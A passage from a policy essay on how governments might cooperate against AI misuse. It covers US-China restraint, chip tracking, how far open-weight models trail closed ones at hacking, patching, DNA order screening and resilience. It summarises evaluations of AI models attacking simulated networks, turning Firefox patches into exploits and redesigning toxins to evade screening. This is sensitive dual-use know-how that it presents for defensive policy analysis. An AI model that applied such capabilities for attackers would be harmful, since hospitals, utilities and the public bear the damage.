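In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo proposes that the United States begin without China by restraining its own companies, and then invite China to match it. For example, it could require the companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research. Kokotajlo believes that this would also slow Chinese developers, because they copy so much from American ones. The proposal needs no inspections in China, but American politicians would have to accept a smaller lead before China had promised to match the restraints.

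For now, Chatham House and Friedman have the stronger argument. When Trump and Xi met in November 2026, Trump opposed even general global rules, and neither government has offered to let the other into its data centres. Friedman suggests starting with narrower steps, such as notifications, supervised visits to declared civilian sites and concessions that either side can reverse. These steps would not stop a determined cheat, but they would give both governments some experience of checking each other before they had to rely on those checks.

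Cooperation against criminals and terrorists is more promising, because it does not require either government to limit itself. In the Brookings and Tsinghua University essays, Kyle Chan and Zheng Lefeng both take this approach, treating dangerous private groups as a threat their governments share. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, which defends the sabotage proposal, starts from a much more competitive position but reaches a similar view. It argues that powerful states can deter one another but cannot reliably deter private groups, so they have to keep large amounts of compute away from those groups. It compares this to America's interest in Russia knowing where Russian nuclear material is.

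The shared interest is limited, because states may disagree about who counts as a rogue actor. Hendrycks and his co-authors include small pariah states as well as terrorists among the "rogue actors" who should not get AI chips. The United States would put North Korea and Iran on that list, but China has close ties with both. Governments have also often passed off their own hackers as private gangs, and a state that did so could ask for details of the investigation into them.

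Chip tracking causes another disagreement, because a system that kept chips from terrorists would also help the United States enforce its export controls. TechRepublic's *Banned Nvidia AI Chips Keep Reaching China Despite US Crackdown* quotes China's complaint that Washington is "overstretching the concept of national security".

The two governments could avoid that dispute by starting with groups both already consider criminal. Each could track chips inside its own borders and keep the records to itself. It would warn the other only when it found that such a group had acquired many chips or was using a model to prepare an attack.

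## What protects against actors too small to find?

A small group that runs a downloaded model on a few dozen chips is invisible to satellites and leaves no records with the model's developer. Someone who rents chips for a weekend leaves a customer record, but it may hold only a false name and one ordinary payment. Governments can protect people from such actors without finding them by removing weaknesses that any attacker might use and by slowing the spread of the most dangerous abilities.

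Even the largest open-weight models run on equipment that a small group could rent. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, as Maier notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). At half a byte each, the parameters take up 1.4 terabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 18 chips could store the model, and three standard eight-chip servers would have room to run it.

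### How far behind are open-weight models?

What an attacker can do without leaving such records depends on the best open-weight model available. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open and closed models by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first matched or beat the open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

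Other general measures give slightly longer gaps between closed and open models. Epoch AI found that the gap averaged four months from January to May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. It calculates that the best closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones can.

Public tests probably overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trail closed ones by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private questions. A likely reason is that some developers train their models on public questions, deliberately or by accident. All these comparisons also leave out the stronger closed models that companies have not released.

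For hacking, the most useful figures come from Britain's AI Security Institute, which runs its own private tests. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it matched a closed model almost seven months older. In 2025 the institute measured gaps of six to ten months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reached a similar figure for GLM-5.3 in October.

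Open models can become more dangerous even if they stay the same number of months behind closed ones, because both kinds keep improving. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports that Lyptus Research found the length of hacking tasks models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Lyptus also put open models 5.7 months behind closed ones, so an attacker with an open model can manage tasks about half as long as the best closed models can, and about twice as long as open models could half a year earlier.

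Models are quickly getting better at the institute's simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got to step 11 on average. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that a month later, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-run company would be a harder target. But by December the institute had built three networks with stronger security, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well on them as a leading closed model from June.

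### The same ability gets cheaper

Once a model can do something, other developers usually find ways to do it with less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that rate continued, a training run that needs 1,000 H100s today would need 125 in two years and about 16 in four, few enough to escape registration under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty.

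Running a model also gets cheaper. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, tasks that both models solved every time cost an average of $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later. AISI ran the open model through other providers, so the actual cost may differ. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models of a year earlier or less. That finding dates from August 2025 and concerns general ability, so small models may do worse on long attacks. Governments should still expect most abilities now confined to a few companies to reach people with a single good computer, and plan for this to take perhaps one or two years.

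### Finding and patching software flaws

A patch protects a computer from anyone who would exploit the flaw it fixes, even if nobody has identified them. Microsoft published a fix two months before the WannaCry attack of May 2017. Computers that had it were safe from the worm, even though several governments did not jointly blame North Korea until December. The worm disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, and Britain's National Audit Office concluded that the infected organisations could have protected themselves with fairly simple steps.

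Organisations are slow to take those steps. The security company Bitsight (2024) found in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* that organisations took a median of 174 days to fix flaws that attackers were already using, and 621 days to fix others. The first figure is about the time by which open models lag behind closed ones in hacking. If a closed model finds a flaw on the day the model is released, many organisations will still not have fixed it when an open model can find it too.

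Patches can also help attackers. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can read a security fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim. Software makers can shorten this interval by shipping fixes faster, or by withholding the code for a fix until the update is out.

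Governments would have to agree to tell software makers about the flaws they discover, but their intelligence agencies may prefer to keep those flaws secret and use them for spying. The NSA reportedly knew about the flaw behind WannaCry for years before somebody stole and published its tool for exploiting it. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours, which gives officials a chance to use the flaws before a patch exists.

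A country that refuses to cooperate does limited damage here. The flaws it keeps secret stay open everywhere, but it cannot stop others from fixing the ones they find. A country that runs a shared service could do more damage by withdrawing. In April 2025, the American government extended its funding for the catalogue that gives each known flaw a common reference number just before that funding ran out.

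### Early access for defenders

Defenders have a head start in the months before open models catch up with the strongest closed ones, provided they can use those closed models first. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed an open letter asking AI companies to give defenders this access. They also asked governments to provide capable defensive AI to hospitals, water utilities and local authorities (Coker, 2026, *Window to Tackle Surge in AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks Narrowing*). The letter is a plea for action, and some signatories sell such tools, so it does not show that giving defenders access works.

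Better evidence comes from a contest run by DARPA, the American military research agency. In the 2025 final, the teams' AI systems found 54 of the 70 flaws the organisers had planted in widely used open-source software, and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. The average task cost about $152. The contest shows that AI can find and repair software flaws cheaply, but not that a hospital with two IT staff could test and install the repairs.

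Governments would have to agree on which defenders qualify to use the models and allow the models to be supplied across borders. American officials can currently decide both alone. A foreign water company that relied on one of the Anthropic models withdrawn in June would have lost access overnight.

A developer in any country can also end the head start for everybody by publishing the weights of a model as good as the closed ones, because attackers everywhere can download it the same day. Early access therefore depends heavily on what developers do before release.

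### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot noticed that Kimi K3.1 Pro got steadily better at hacking during training, although nobody had tried to teach it this skill. Maier explains that the company traced the ability to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and the developer rewards success. Moonshot removed both before publishing the weights and kept the ordinary programming material.

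It then measured the effect with a test that gives a model the source code of real software such as the Linux kernel, a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and three attempts to write an attack that takes control of the program. Constantin (2026) gives the results in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
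| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. That would stop some attackers who needed one particular flaw to work. But the new model would otherwise have gained 57 percentage points over Kimi K3, and the removal reduced that gain by less than ten points, about a sixth. This is probably because writing an attack takes much the same skill as ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model still came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents. An attacker can also fine-tune the published weights on freely available hacking material.

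Removing dangerous knowledge from a model may work better in biology, where it is easier to separate from useful knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered material related to biological weapons out of a model's training data before training began. The filtering did little harm to the model's other abilities, and 10,000 steps of fine-tuning meant to restore the missing knowledge failed to do so. However, the model was small, and it could still use the missing information if a user supplied it.

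Moonshot's restraint also did little to reduce the risk worldwide, because an attacker could download DeepSeek's model instead. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) identified the underlying problem as the lack of a common standard for releasing weights, which lets one company freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the American framework for reviewing new models does not yet cover open ones. The British and American institutes published their test results for Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. If they had found something alarming, neither government could have ordered a Chinese company to delay the release.

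Governments might accept a rule close to the one Moonshot says it follows. The company does not want open weights to advance the frontier of hacking ability, and says that Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Governments could agree on a minimum delay and a common test, which their institutes already know how to run. The rule would have to include China and the United States, where the leading open-weight models come from. It would give defenders more time but would not permanently keep the ability from attackers.

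### Screening DNA orders

An AI model can help someone design a dangerous virus, but that person still has to make it, and the easiest way to get the genetic material is to buy it from a company that makes DNA to order. Companies that screen their orders compare each sequence with those of known pathogens and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it. They can do this without knowing whether the customer had help from AI.

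Screening has failed some tests. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled their orders for disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. In *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening against Generative Protein Design Tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins so that their sequences looked unfamiliar, and screening software missed many of them. The software's makers then improved it without having an attacker to study, and it caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. Nobody can say how many attacks screening has prevented, because people it deters leave no record.

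Governments would have to agree on which sequences to screen for and how closely to check customers. Suppliers would also need a way to compare refused orders, because otherwise a buyer could get one piece from each of several companies. If one country stayed out, it would weaken screening far more than patching. The members of the main industry group say they represent about 80% of the world's capacity, but an attacker needs only one supplier among the rest. Other governments could put commercial pressure on companies that don't screen by requiring their laboratories to buy only from those that do, but they would struggle to intercept a few drops of liquid in the post.

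### Shared emergency response

When prevention fails, a fast emergency response limits the damage, and it can start before anyone knows who attacked. In April 2022 Ukraine's computer emergency team, working with the security company ESET and Microsoft, found malicious software that was about to shut down electrical substations. Ukrainian officials said they stopped it in time. Ukraine had years of experience and close foreign partners, so most countries could not expect to do as well.

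Costa Rica fared worse in the same month. Ransomware disabled the finance ministry's tax and customs systems, and the new president declared a national emergency in May. Foreign governments and companies sent help, but the United States did not announce its $25 million package to strengthen the country's defences until March 2023. These are single cases, and there is no good measurement of how much shared response reduces losses.

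To respond jointly, governments need to agree in advance on whom to call, whether foreign experts may enter a victim's systems, what they may take away and who pays. Lawyers cannot settle those questions well in the middle of an attack. If a country stays out, its victims lose the help, and others lose the warning they would have got from the first victims. Hijacked servers there may also stay online longer.

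### Should resilience come before detection?

Some researchers think governments should put most of their effort into measures like these. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi and colleagues argue that controlling who gets a capability becomes less feasible as more developers can build it, so societies have to reduce the harm it does once it has spread. Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", which governments should use to prepare. Unlike searching for hidden actors, building resilience also does not involve inspecting innocent businesses or risking war by accusing the wrong country.

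The argument is convincing for most hacking. An attack damages a company, but the company can restore its systems and other companies can learn from what happened. The argument is much less convincing for a contagious engineered virus, because a single successful attack could kill millions before anyone had a vaccine.

If 100 hidden groups each attempt one attack and defences independently stop each attempt with 99% probability, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. That would be an excellent result against ransomware but a disaster with a pandemic virus. The chance would fall to just under 10% if defences stopped 99.9% of attempts, or if they still stopped 99% but only ten groups had the ability to try. Cutting the number of capable groups tenfold therefore reduces the risk about as much as cutting the defences' failure rate tenfold, and governments have reason to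 do both for harms that societies cannot absorb. Removing biological data before release and screening DNA orders do more to keep the ability scarce than searching for computers would, because these groups need so few of them.

Another objection to relying on resilience is that attackers can adapt faster than some defenders. Papadatos of SaferAI, a risk-management organisation, points out in The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital cannot do. The same article reports an argument that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, made after his company defended itself with an open-weight model. He argued that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, which Papadatos thinks is overstated.

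Poorer countries are slower still. *Global Impact of the First Year of COVID-19 Vaccination* (Watson et al., 2022) estimated that vaccines prevented millions of deaths worldwide in that year, but that low-income countries could have avoided another 45% of their deaths if they had met the target of vaccinating a fifth of their people by the end of 2021. Wealthy countries had bought most of the early supply. Defensive AI could spread more evenly, because a copy of an open-weight model is free and a run can cost about a dollar at advertised prices. But staff who can act on what it finds are scarce, and so is the money to replace old equipment that no longer receives patches.

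Wealthy governments have a selfish reason to pay for better computer defences and laboratories in other countries. Attackers often route their work through hijacked computers in countries with weak defences, and a virus released in a city without good laboratories would probably spread to several other cities before anyone identified it.
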